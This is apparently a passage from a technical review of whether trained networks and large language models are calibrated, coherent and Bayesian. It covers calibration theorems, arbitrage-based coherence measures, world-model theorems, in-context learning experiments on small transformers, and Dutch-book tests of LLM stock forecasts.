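If no permitted adjustment lowers the squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. This condition is fairly demanding because the bound is the square root of the largest possible reduction, so a reduction of 0.01 allows a calibration error of up to 0.1. A similar theorem covers log loss, with adjustments to the log odds instead of the probabilities.

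A predictor can have the lowest loss in a restricted class and still be poorly calibrated. Logistic regression, for example, fits a fixed S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of its inputs. In one of Błasiok and colleagues' examples, each case has a single input. Half the cases are negative, with inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive case is 50% throughout the overlap, but the prediction of the best logistic regression rises across it. As a result, only half of the cases given a 75% probability are positive, while all of those given 85% are. Flattening the curve in the middle would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't produce a curve of that shape.

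A deep network can compute any of the permitted adjustments with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues think it plausible that gradient descent would find an adjustment that easily lowers the loss, but they call this speculative. They prove that if training minimizes squared error plus λ times some measure of complexity, and an adjustment raises the complexity by at most 1, then the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives a guarantee for another form of regularized training. Neither result covers gradient descent on a modern language model.

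The condition also concerns the loss on new data. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly but were often badly overconfident, because their loss on new images was much higher. Large language models see much of their training text only once, so their training loss is a good guide to their loss on new text.

### From tokens to meanings

A language model's loss measures how well it predicts tokens. But a person who asks for the capital of France wants to know how confident the model is that the answer is Paris, whether it writes "Paris" or "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured this confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model is calibrated if this share matches how often the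 most common answer is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain in three steps why a model might be calibrated in this sense, and they fully prove only the first. They prove that calibration on meanings is equivalent to a kind of local optimality: the loss would not fall if the model made all the answers in its largest group more or less likely, by an amount that depends on its confidence. Second, they assume that pretraining leaves no improvement that the model could easily learn. The third step is to work out which improvements are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make answers that mean Paris less likely, it has to know from the first token how likely it is to end up with one. They prove that a small circuit can make the adjustment if the model has such estimates, but they don't prove that training would find the circuit.

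This account predicts good calibration in *base models*, which have only been pretrained, when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after fine-tuning on rewards or preferences, which replaces the log loss with another objective. It also gives no reason to expect calibration when the model reasons step by step, because the model can't reliably predict at the start what it will conclude.

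Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Many fine-tuned models were overconfident. In one family of three models, the base model and the one fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than the one trained further on preferences. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on math. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was nearly always right but often made up well under 100% of the samples.

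They also trained small add-ons to base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. The models whose answer distributions were easier to predict this way were better calibrated. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the test doesn't use the correct answers. The main limitation is that most models in use have had the kind of fine-tuning that the theory leaves out, and many reason before they answer.

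### Coherence by degrees

A network can be well calibrated on each kind of question and still contradict itself between them. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) measures such contradictions by *arbitrage profit*, the largest guaranteed profit per share that a bettor can make by trading shares in claims at the stated probabilities. In the earlier Dutch book, the agent gave 0.51 both to rain and to no rain. It loses two cents on two shares, so the arbitrage profit is 0.01. That is also how far each probability has to move for the two to add up to 1. In general, the arbitrage profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities, measured by the largest change to any one of them.

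Dragonevskiy limits the bettor to sets of at most *k* claims that a rule of inference connects. With *k* = 2, the bettor can compare a claim with its negation, or with the same claim in other words. With *k* = 3, it can also use rules such as transitivity. Suppose a network assigns probability 0.9 to "Ann is taller than Bea", 0.9 to "Bea is taller than Cat" and 0.5 to "Ann is taller than Cat", and the probabilities of each claim and its negation add up to 1. The bettor can't profit by comparing a claim with its negation. But the first two claims imply the third, so the third probability would have to be at least 0.8 to be coherent with the other two. A bettor who sells one share in each of the first two claims and buys one in the third gains at least 30 cents on three shares, an arbitrage profit of 0.1 per share.

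For fixed *k*, a computer can check all of these sets in polynomial time. A thousand claims contain about 166 million triples, each quick to check, but checking that all thousand probabilities are jointly coherent is NP-hard. Unlike the polynomial-time traders of logical induction, these bettors need only one round, so a single set of answers can show that a network fails at level *k*.

Local coherence also limits how fast confidence can fall in a chain of reasoning. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.99 to its starting claim and takes ten steps, each adding a premise that also has probability 0.99. The conclusion's probability is then at least 0.89 if every step is coherent, and at least 0.79 if each step may violate coherence by up to 0.01.

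Dragonevskiy's conclusion that any bounded agent can be coherent only to some degree doesn't follow from the NP-hardness. An agent that treated every elementary claim as false, and worked out compound claims from that, would be perfectly coherent with very little computation, though useless. It is hard to check whether arbitrary probabilities are coherent, or to be coherent while also respecting everything one has learned.

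### Two authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy's second theorem concerns a perfect next-token predictor. Half of a corpus comes from an author who always asserts some claim φ, and half from an author who always denies it. Each writes in a favorite style 90% of the time and in the other's favorite style 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a text in the first author's favorite style comes from that author with probability 0.9. The predictor therefore gives φ a probability of 0.9 in that style and 0.1 in the other.

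A bettor can sell a share in φ for 90 cents in the first style and buy one for 10 cents in the second. The shares cancel whether or not φ is true, so the bettor keeps 80 cents. If each author uses their favorite style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the gain is ρ. The theorem gives ρ as the arbitrage profit, but by Dragonevskiy's definition it should be ρ/2, because the bettor trades two shares.

More data can't remove this incoherence, since the predictor is already perfect. Training works against coherence here, because a network that gave φ a probability of 0.5 in both styles would have a log loss of 1 bit on each assertion or denial, compared with 0.47 bits for the perfect predictor. Even if a network's average loss on these sentences is only within 0.01 bits of the minimum, its two probabilities for φ must differ by at least 0.72. But if a claim rarely comes up, a network could be far from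 optimal on it with almost no effect on its total loss.

One objection is that the predictor has done nothing irrational, because style is evidence about who is writing and a good reasoner uses evidence. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that the two probabilities have to match only when whoever deploys the network has declared the two phrasings equivalent. A user who asks a question in one style hasn't been drawn at random from the authors in the corpus, and the choice of style is no evidence about φ. The incoherence is then a mismatch between the loss, which rewards imitating authors, and what people want from an assistant.

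In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) is more cautious about such comparisons. He recommends giving a model one role, such as weather forecaster, and testing its coherence within that role, because it isn't clear that probabilities should agree across roles. This is sensible if a prompt tells the model whom to imitate. But someone who asks the same question in English and then in Russian isn't asking for two characters, so Dragonevskiy's reply seems right for ordinary questions. In the objection, 0.9 is justified only as the probability that the author will assert φ. If the two authors are equally reliable, the probability that φ is *true* is the same in both styles.

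The theorem depends on the network answering questions the way it continues text. Fine-tuning could change that, so the theorem doesn't show that every chatbot must be incoherent across styles.

### World models from success at goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from success at goals instead of low loss. Their theorem has three conditions:

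1. The environment has finitely many states, the agent always sees the current one, and it can get from any state to any other. The probability of moving from one state to another depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes.
2. The agent has at least two actions, takes a goal as input, and chooses without randomizing.
3. For every goal with up to *n* subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Goals can offer a choice between several sequences of subgoals.

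Given these conditions, one can estimate every transition probability *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof uses goals that can be met in either of two ways. Suppose pressing a switch turns on a light 30% of the time. A robot succeeds if it raises its left arm and the light then comes on at most *k* times in ten presses, or if it raises its right arm and the light then comes on more than *k* times. The light comes on at most twice with probability 38% and at most three times with probability 65%. A robot that maximizes its chance of success therefore raises its right arm when *k* is 2 and its left arm when *k* is 3. An observer who sees only which arm it raises for each *k* can tell that the switch works about 30% of the time.

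The guarantee improves slowly as goals get longer. For a perfect agent and a transition with a probability of 50%, the error bound is 7 percentage points with goals of 101 subgoals, and reaching one percentage point takes about 5,000. Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model, since Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal one put no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

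They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the third condition. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities shrank roughly like 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals with low average regret.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the goals in the proof are almost questions about probabilities. An agent that answers enough of them correctly must contain the answers in some form. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan.

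*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent could raise an arm at random, then pursue the matching sequence as well as possible, and have at least half the best chance of success, though its choice of arm would reveal nothing. The extended theorem also covers agents that cannot see the whole state, but its goals still refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, even an optimal agent would not need to know how the states change.

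*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent has low average regret, measured as a fraction of the best possible success. The agent bets on what it would observe if it carried out some plan. If the outcome has a 90% chance, an agent with 1% regret bets on the wrong side about 1.1% of the time. If the outcome has a 51% chance, the same regret allows it to bet wrong about a quarter of the time. Low regret therefore guarantees only that the agent makes the distinctions that matter for its bets.

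Some of these distinctions require memory. Suppose an event is 90% likely in one corridor and 10% likely in another, and the corridors look identical, so the agent can only tell them apart by remembering where it has been. An agent whose memory doesn't separate the two cases has to bet the same way in both, and its average regret is at least 44%. But perfect bets at even odds generally show only which outcomes are more likely than not. To recover the probabilities themselves, Nayebi needs bets that compare the event with lotteries of various known odds.

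### What the results rule out in a finite network

Unlike the limit theorems about logical inductors, these results apply to networks after a finite amount of training. They exclude quite different things:

| Result | Premise | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | No simple adjustment of the outputs lowers the loss on new data | Large, systematic over- or underconfidence |
| Two authors | Nearly perfect prediction of authors who disagree and differ in style | The same probability for the disputed claim in every style |
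| World models | Success close to the best possible at a rich set of long goals | Choices that carry no accurate information about how the environment works |

The premise of the calibration theorem is the easiest to test. Developers can fit an adjustment on some held-out data and see whether it lowers the loss on the rest. But the premise is nearly equivalent to calibration, so this test is almost the same as measuring calibration directly. The theorem is useful mainly as a reason to expect calibration in untested networks, and that use requires assuming that training removes easy errors.

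Using the two-author theorem requires knowing how often a corpus asserts a claim in each style. Researchers can set these frequencies in an artificial corpus, but would find them hard to measure across the text of the internet.

Applying the world-model theorems requires an estimate of δ, which depends on the best possible chance of success. If an agent succeeds at a goal 80% of the time, δ is at most 0.2 for that goal, since no agent can do better than 100%. But the most informative goals are those near the switch from one arm to the other, where even a perfect agent often fails. Nobody can tell whether an agent is doing nearly as well as possible on those goals without already knowing the transition probabilities. Researchers know them in a 20-state test environment, but not for a language model working on real tasks.

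## Controlled experiments on small transformers

When researchers generate a network's training data from a simple random process, they can calculate the best possible prediction at every step and measure how close the network comes to it. Most of these experiments use small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

In many of the tasks, the network has to infer which of several processes generated its input sequence. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a network uses examples in its input to improve its predictions without changing its weights. The best possible predictor starts with a prior over the processes and updates it by Bayes' rule. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) calls such tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" and reports that transformers can match the exact Bayesian predictions in them. But those predictions depend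 on the prior, and the same training data can support more than one prior.

### Memorizing and generalizing

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on a fixed collection of *D* tasks, with *D* between 4 and 4,096. In the simplest version, each task is an urn with its own mix of colored balls. Every training sequence consists of draws with replacement from one of these urns, and the network predicts the next color.

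Two Bayesian predictors are natural here. The *memorizing predictor* assumes that the balls come from one of the *D* training urns. It averages the urns' mixes, weighting each by the probability it gives to the balls drawn so far. The *generalizing predictor* treats every possible mix as equally likely before any balls are drawn, so it adds one to the count of each color and divides by the new total.

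Suppose there are only two training urns of red and blue balls, one 90% red and the other 20% red. After five red and five blue draws, the memorizing predictor assigns a 95% probability to the second urn and a 24% probability to the next ball being red. The generalizing predictor assigns red 50%. The memorizing predictor does better on average if the balls come from one of the two training urns, while the generalizing predictor does better on new urns.

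The other two tasks have the same structure. In linear regression, the network receives inputs with noisy outputs generated from a hidden list of coefficients. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, while the memorizing predictor averages over the *D* lists from training. In classification, the network receives labeled items and then a noisy copy of one of them. The generalizing predictor copies the label of similar items in the sequence, while the memorizing predictor uses the labels of the training items and ignores the rest of the sequence.

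In all three settings, networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and networks trained on many tasks behaved like the generalizing one. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks first generalized and later switched to memorizing. Training loss alone doesn't explain the generalization, because the memorizing predictor nearly always has the lower loss on the training tasks.

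### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch by treating training as Bayesian too. They imagine a learner that gives each of the two predictors some probability and updates these probabilities on the training data. Let η be the log odds in favor of the memorizing predictor. The network's output should then be an average of the two predictors' outputs, with a weight of 1/(1 + *e*^(−η)) on the memorizing one. For a network trained for *N* steps on *D* tasks, their formula is

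η(*N*, *D*) = γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L*(*D*) − Δ*K*(*D*)^β.

The first term is the evidence from the training data, where Δ*L*(*D*) is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. For a perfect Bayesian learner, this evidence would grow in proportion to *N*. Networks use their data less efficiently, and their loss typically approaches its final value like 1/*N*^α. The sum of 1/*n*^α over the first *N* steps grows like *N*^(1−α), which Wurgaft and colleagues use as the effective amount of data, with a constant γ setting the scale.

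The second term comes from the prior, which favors simple predictors. A predictor *Q* has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−*K*(*Q*)^β), where *K*(*Q*) is the size in bits of its program and stored data after compression. Δ*K*(*D*)^β is log 2 times the difference between *K*^β for the memorizing predictor and *K*^β for the generalizing one. This term grows with *D* because the memorizing predictor must store every urn's mix.

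Early in training the second term dominates and the network generalizes. The first term grows until it overtakes the second, and the network switches to memorizing. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

*N*\* = [Δ*K*(*D*)^β / (γΔ*L*(*D*))]^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term or halving the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss makes the switch come four times as late. If there are so many tasks that the two predictors make almost identical predictions, Δ*L* is close to zero and the network may never switch in practice.

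### What three fitted parameters predict

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the networks' outputs on 80% of the combinations of *N* and *D*, and kept the other 20% for testing. They did this in 72 settings with different network widths, sequence lengths and numbers of dimensions, each with 11 training runs. The formula's predictions matched the networks' outputs with a mean *R*² of 0.97 in regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task. Removing any of the three parameters made the match worse. An earlier method fits the balance between the predictors separately for every combination of *N* and *D*, so it needs more than 900 parameters in many settings and cannot predict a new combination.

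The test combinations came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so the good match mostly shows that the formula interpolates well. The formula's new predictions are a harder test. It predicts, for example, that networks move toward the memorizing predictor even when there are many tasks. Earlier researchers had concluded that, above some number of tasks, more training only brings a network closer to the generalizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such networks do get closer to the generalizing predictor, but approach the memorizing one even faster.

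Another prediction is that *N*\* grows more than proportionally with *D*. To check this, they trained networks on 256 tasks for two million steps and on 512 tasks for ten million. As predicted, the switch came disproportionately later with more tasks, but the last two switches they observed did not fit the formula because the networks moved toward memorizing more slowly than it predicts.

The evidence for a third prediction, that behavior changes rapidly near the switch, is weaker. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the change on S-shaped curves they fitted to the data, and such curves change rapidly in the middle regardless of the data.

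The paper also reports several limits. The formula works only after an initial period of training, whose end is set by a rule of thumb. Its output predictions were tested only on sequences from the training tasks. With a constant learning rate, many networks stopped partway to the memorizing predictor, which the formula doesn't allow. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped, but not reliably. In regression, this worked with a 500-step learning-rate warmup but failed with a 5,000-step one.

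In three classification settings, the formula failed until the generalizing predictor's program size was multiplied by five. The two predictors' programs are about equally long in those settings, but memorizing a few items is evidently much easier for transformers than copying a label from the sequence. Critics of resource rationality object to this kind of adjustment to a resource penalty after a failed prediction. The adjustment affected only three of the 72 settings, but it suggests that the length of a compressed program is a poor measure of what is simple for a transformer.

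Others have since found the same basic pattern. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) studies a model simple enough to analyze mathematically. The model's training loss keeps falling whether there are few tasks or many, but its test loss rises when there are few and falls when there are many. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares four Bayesian predictors instead of two. With unlimited memory, the best memorizing predictor should have a lower loss than the best generalizing one, but the paper notes that a transformer's architecture could reverse this order when there are many tasks.

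### Choosing the simpler hypothesis

The preference for simplicity in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula operates during training, but trained networks can also favor simple hypotheses within a single sequence. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on an even mix of two kinds of Markov chain. In an order-1 chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last symbol, and in an order-3 chain they depend on the last three. An order-3 chain can match any order-1 chain if its probabilities don't vary with the two older symbols. Even so, when the transformers were given a new order-1 sequence, they based their predictions on how often each symbol had followed the current one, without using the longer patterns.

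Bayes' rule explains why. For a sequence *X* of *T* symbols from an alphabet of *V*, the log probability of *X* under chains of order *s* is approximately

log *P*(*X*|*s*) ≈ (best fit to *X*) − ½*V*^*s*(*V* − 1) log *T*.

Specifying the chain requires choosing *V*^*s*(*V* − 1) probabilities. With three symbols, that is 6 for order 1 and 54 for order 3. For a sequence of 300 symbols, each probability adds about 4 bits to the penalty, so the order-3 hypothesis has a penalty about 197 bits larger. If the sequence comes from an order-1 chain, the order-3 hypothesis gains only about 35 bits by fitting chance patterns more closely. If the true order is 3, the order-3 hypothesis's advantage in fit grows in proportion to *T* and eventually outweighs the extra penalty.

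Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-3 Markov chains, and these models used order-3 statistics even on order-1 sequences. So the preference for simplicity is not automatic in transformers but depended on the mix of training data, which supplied the prior.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) reports a case where the network fails although the Bayesian answer is easy to calculate. Each sequence gives examples of a rule that maps the symbols 0 to 15 to one another. Half the time the rule is a *rotation*, which adds the same number to every symbol and wraps around after 15. Otherwise it is a random one-to-one mapping. If the first two examples fit the same rotation, the odds are 15 to 1 that the rule is a rotation. If the third also fits, the odds are 210 to 1.

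A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned this well. The uncertainty in its predictions, measured by their entropy, differed from the ideal by 0.12 bits on average. For a network with 152 million parameters, the difference was 0.005 bits. Dalal and colleagues then gave the symbols new names in every sequence and added a header listing which name stood for which number. Renaming makes no difference to an ideal reasoner, but the small network's error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network with 316 million parameters did hardly better, at 1.17 bits.

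A transformer learned to read the header with 100% accuracy when this was the whole task. When it had to read the header and then add a known number, its accuracy was 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Renaming did no harm when the rule was that symbols swap in pairs, so that if 3 goes to 8, then 8 goes to 3. A network can detect this rule by matching symbols, without knowing which numbers they stand for, and its error was 0.009 bits.

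Dalal and colleagues conclude that transformers can choose between hypotheses in a Bayesian way only if they can check the hypotheses from the tokens themselves. This fits their results, but it describes what gradient descent learns and can't be derived from Bayes' rule, under which the named and renamed versions are the same problem.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

These comparisons all concern the network's outputs, but other experiments look for Bayesian beliefs inside the network. Their data come from a *hidden Markov model*, a random source that moves between hidden states and emits tokens that depend on them. An observer who sees only the tokens can predict them as well as possible by keeping a probability for each hidden state and updating these probabilities after each token.

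The source that researchers have studied most is called Mess3, and has three states and three tokens. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability *x* and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the token that matches its state with probability α, and each of the other tokens with probability (1 − α)/2. (This α is unrelated to the one in the formula for η.) If *b* is the observer's belief, written as a row of three probabilities, the full Bayesian update after token *z* is

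*b*′ = *b* *T*^(*z*) / (*b* *T*^(*z*) **1**).

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the matrix *T*^(*z*) is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* and emitting *z*. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose α = 0.6, *x* = 0.15, and the three states are equally likely at first. If the first token matches state 1, the probability of state 1 rises from 33% to 60%. Because the source may then move, the probability falls to 48% before the next token. A second token that matches state 1 raises it to 73%.

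A belief about three states corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The beliefs reached after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Mess3 and recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers (here 64 per token) that each layer reads and adds to. A linear map from these numbers to the triangle reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the sequences also worked on the other 80%. The fractal did not appear when they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, and the map became more accurate during training.

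Shai and colleagues also used a source that repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. Several beliefs about this source give the same probability for the next bit but different probabilities for later ones. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between beliefs with an *R*² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-bit predictions with an *R*² of only 0.31. So the network kept information needed to predict later bits, although its training loss scored only the next bit. The linear map had to use all the layers together, because no single layer contained the whole belief.

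An optimal predictor has to keep this information in some form, but not necessarily a linear one. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly, even though no linear map recovers the beliefs from it. The linear representation that gradient descent produces is therefore an experimental finding, not a consequence of the theory of optimal prediction.

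### The update that attention can carry out

Shai and colleagues showed that the network represents the beliefs but did not test how it computes them. The full update processes the sequence one token at a time, with each step depending on the previous result, but a transformer layer processes all the tokens in parallel. Its *attention heads* pass information between positions. Each head adds to every position a weighted sum of vectors from that position and earlier ones, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

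Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what is left of the Bayesian update under this restriction. In their *constrained update*, every token shifts the belief as if it were the only token the observer had seen, and the shifts are added together. If π is the belief before any tokens, the constrained belief at position *d* is

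*r* = π + Σₛ [*P*(state at *d* | token at *s*) − π],

where the sum runs over all positions *s* up to *d*. In Mess3, each shift shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3*x* for every step that has passed since the token. In the earlier example that factor is 0.55. The second token adds 27 percentage points to the probability of state 1 and the first adds 15, for a total of 75%, close to the full update's 73%. After five such tokens in a row, the constrained update gives 90% and the full one 81%. The constrained belief isn't always a probability. If α were 0.9, two matching tokens would bring it to 121%.

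The constrained update predicts that a head's attention to a token *n* places back is proportional to (1 − 3*x*)ⁿ, whichever token it is. It also predicts that the vectors for the three tokens point toward the corners of a triangle, and that the activations just after attention form a different fractal from that of the full Bayesian beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues found all of this in one-layer transformers. The second half of the layer, which processes each position separately, then reshapes the fractal into that of the Bayesian beliefs, but the researchers have no formula for this step.

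They saw the decay in attention first and built part of the theory around it, so that match is not independent evidence. Sources with *x* above one third, where the factor 1 − 3*x* is negative, are a better test. If *x* is 0.5, the source always leaves its current state, so a token that pointed to state 1 one step ago is now evidence against state 1. A token's influence then alternates between positive and negative as the token recedes. A single head can't produce this pattern, because its attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head did predict worse on such sources and had the wrong geometry. In transformers with two heads, one head carried the positive part and the other the negative part, as the theory requires. We could not predict from Bayes' rule alone that a network would need a second head once *x* passes one third.

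The theory describes the activations closely only when α is between about 0.2 and 0.6. The vectors that represent the first two tokens of a sequence point opposite to the predicted direction, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why. The detailed correspondence also breaks down in layers with many heads.

### Are the beliefs learned?

Recovering beliefs from a network with a linear map doesn't show that training put them there. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested this with two-layer transformers and a source with four hidden states. A linear map recovered the exact Bayesian beliefs from the trained transformers with an *R*² of 0.93 when the tokens revealed the state easily, 0.85 when they revealed it moderately well, and 0.78 when they barely revealed it. But it did about as well on an untrained transformer with random weights. The last four tokens alone, without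 a network, were enough to recover the beliefs at least as accurately. A transformer with random weights still passes on information about its recent input, and for a source like this one, recent input nearly determines the belief.

This weakens the evidence from linear maps, though less so for the Mess3 experiments, where the map became more accurate during training. Intervening on the network is a more informative test. X replaced the activations at one position with those from another sequence. The network's predictions changed more when the two activations belonged to different inferred states than when they belonged to the same state. The difference was 0.23 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) in the easy version, 0.07 in the moderate one and only 0.002 in the hard one.

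The failure in the hard version is weak evidence about trained networks, because X stopped training as soon as a network's loss came within 0.02 nats of the optimum. In that version, even knowing the hidden state for certain would lower the loss by less than 0.02 nats compared with always predicting the tokens' average frequencies. A network could therefore reach that threshold while ignoring its input.

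*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text somewhat closer to ordinary language. It steers a language model through eight hidden states arranged in a ring to generate text, then trains a second model on that text. A linear map recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs from the second model. It also worked fairly well on a control model that had seen the eight states equally often but had not learned how one state leads to the next. The paper uses the difference in *R*², about 0.08, to estimate how much the second model gained from learning the order of the states. Most of the match therefore came from recognizing the current state once enough text had gone by.

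### How much of the prediction comes from the norm

Wurgaft and colleagues' formula and the constrained update both meet the three conditions for constraining a network, at least in the networks studied. They are the clearest cases so far in which a norm with an added limit quantitatively predicts a network's behavior.

The norm is useful mainly because it shortens the list of candidate functions. A small transformer can compute an enormous range of functions, but Bayes' rule picks out two for the urn task, and neither has free parameters. From the norm alone, however, one would have expected the networks to memorize from the start and to succeed with renamed symbols. The limits that correct such predictions came from what researchers already knew about networks: how loss falls with more data, that training favors simple functions, and how attention combines tokens. Nobody derived these limits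 from a theory of rationality. When researchers didn't know the relevant limit, as with the renamed symbols, they discovered it from the networks' failures.

The limits also differ from the computational limits in bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis, since a transformer of a given size does the same amount of computation whether it memorizes or generalizes. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula penalizes program length, as a stand-in for how hard a program is to find by training. Their results therefore support the general method of resource-rational analysis more than the claim that networks save computation.

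It is harder to say what these experiments imply for large models. In each experiment, the researchers specified how the data was generated and could calculate the ideal predictor from that, often in a line or two. Nobody can do this for the text of the internet, so there is no short list of candidate predictors to start from. Knowing the ideal predictor isn't always enough either. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that an analysis of the ideal learner makes no prediction about sequences held out of training, so its authors based their hypothesis about those sequences on the transformer's architecture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines theoretically how far the guarantees for an ideal Bayesian predictor still hold when a network only approximates it, and describes its answer as a first step.

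## Whether large language models' probabilities are coherent

Nobody can calculate the ideal answer to most questions that people ask large language models. Researchers can still test whether a model is coherent by comparing its answers only with each other, even when the questions are about events that are years away.

### From three probabilities to a sure profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models how likely a stock's return on the next trading day was to fall in certain ranges. They split returns, measured in standard deviations, into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or more. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to only 0.7833.

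A bettor can profit by buying a third of a share in each narrow range and selling a third of a share in the wide one. The purchases cost 26.11 cents and the sale brings in 27.22 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on one of the narrow ranges and pays out the same amount on the wide one. Otherwise, no share pays anything. The bettor keeps 1.11 cents either way and has traded one share in total, so the arbitrage profit is about 0.011.

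With more claims, a computer has to find the best bets. Let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability of claim *i*, and *b*ᵢ the number of shares the bettor buys in it, which is negative if the bettor sells. *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if claim *i* is true in outcome *j* and 0 if it is false. The arbitrage profit is

max over *b* of min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ), with Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is the bettor's total gain in outcome *j*, so the formula selects the bets that maximize the bettor's smallest gain. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The arbitrage profit is also the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities, so raising the two lower probabilities in the example by 0.011 each and lowering the highest by the same amount would make them coherent. Adding claims can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so models can be compared fairly only on the same claims.

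### Fifteen models on the same stocks

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 cases from late 2025, each one stock on one day. They gave the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. The four ranges can be combined into 14 claims whose truth isn't settled in advance, and the models assessed each claim in a separate session. Including all variants, the study used 15 models and 365,100 queries.

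None of the models was coherent. The mean arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 means at least one probability would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the profit was at least 0.01 in 6 of the 100 cases, and rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

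The more coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Accuracy here is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and the models' scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Part of the correlation is automatic, because for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set with a lower total squared error whatever the outcome. Also, little besides coherence improves the score on this task. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster with no insight into any company could use that distribution's probabilities for every stock, be perfectly coherent, and expect to score about 0.205.

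The other experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, which became more incoherent when Andrews and Sarkar added joint claims about two stocks or several days. More claims give a bettor more opportunities, so they also compared sets of equal size. In the linked sets, some of the joint claims had to add up to the probability of a single claim. In the others, the joint claims were spread out so that no such sum was complete. Arbitrage profit was higher in the linked sets, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. The second difference is as large as the model's average profit on the basic task.

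Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had a larger effect, raising the profit as much as tenfold. The two worst were that the user felt optimistic and that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%". A remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% also made the answers less coherent. Mentioning 70% may pull the probabilities of both a claim and its negation toward that number. The two-author theorem predicts a similar dependence on irrelevant features of the prompt, though for pure text predictors.

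When the model assessed all 14 claims in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared. Averaging five separate answers to each claim reduced it only slightly, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times.

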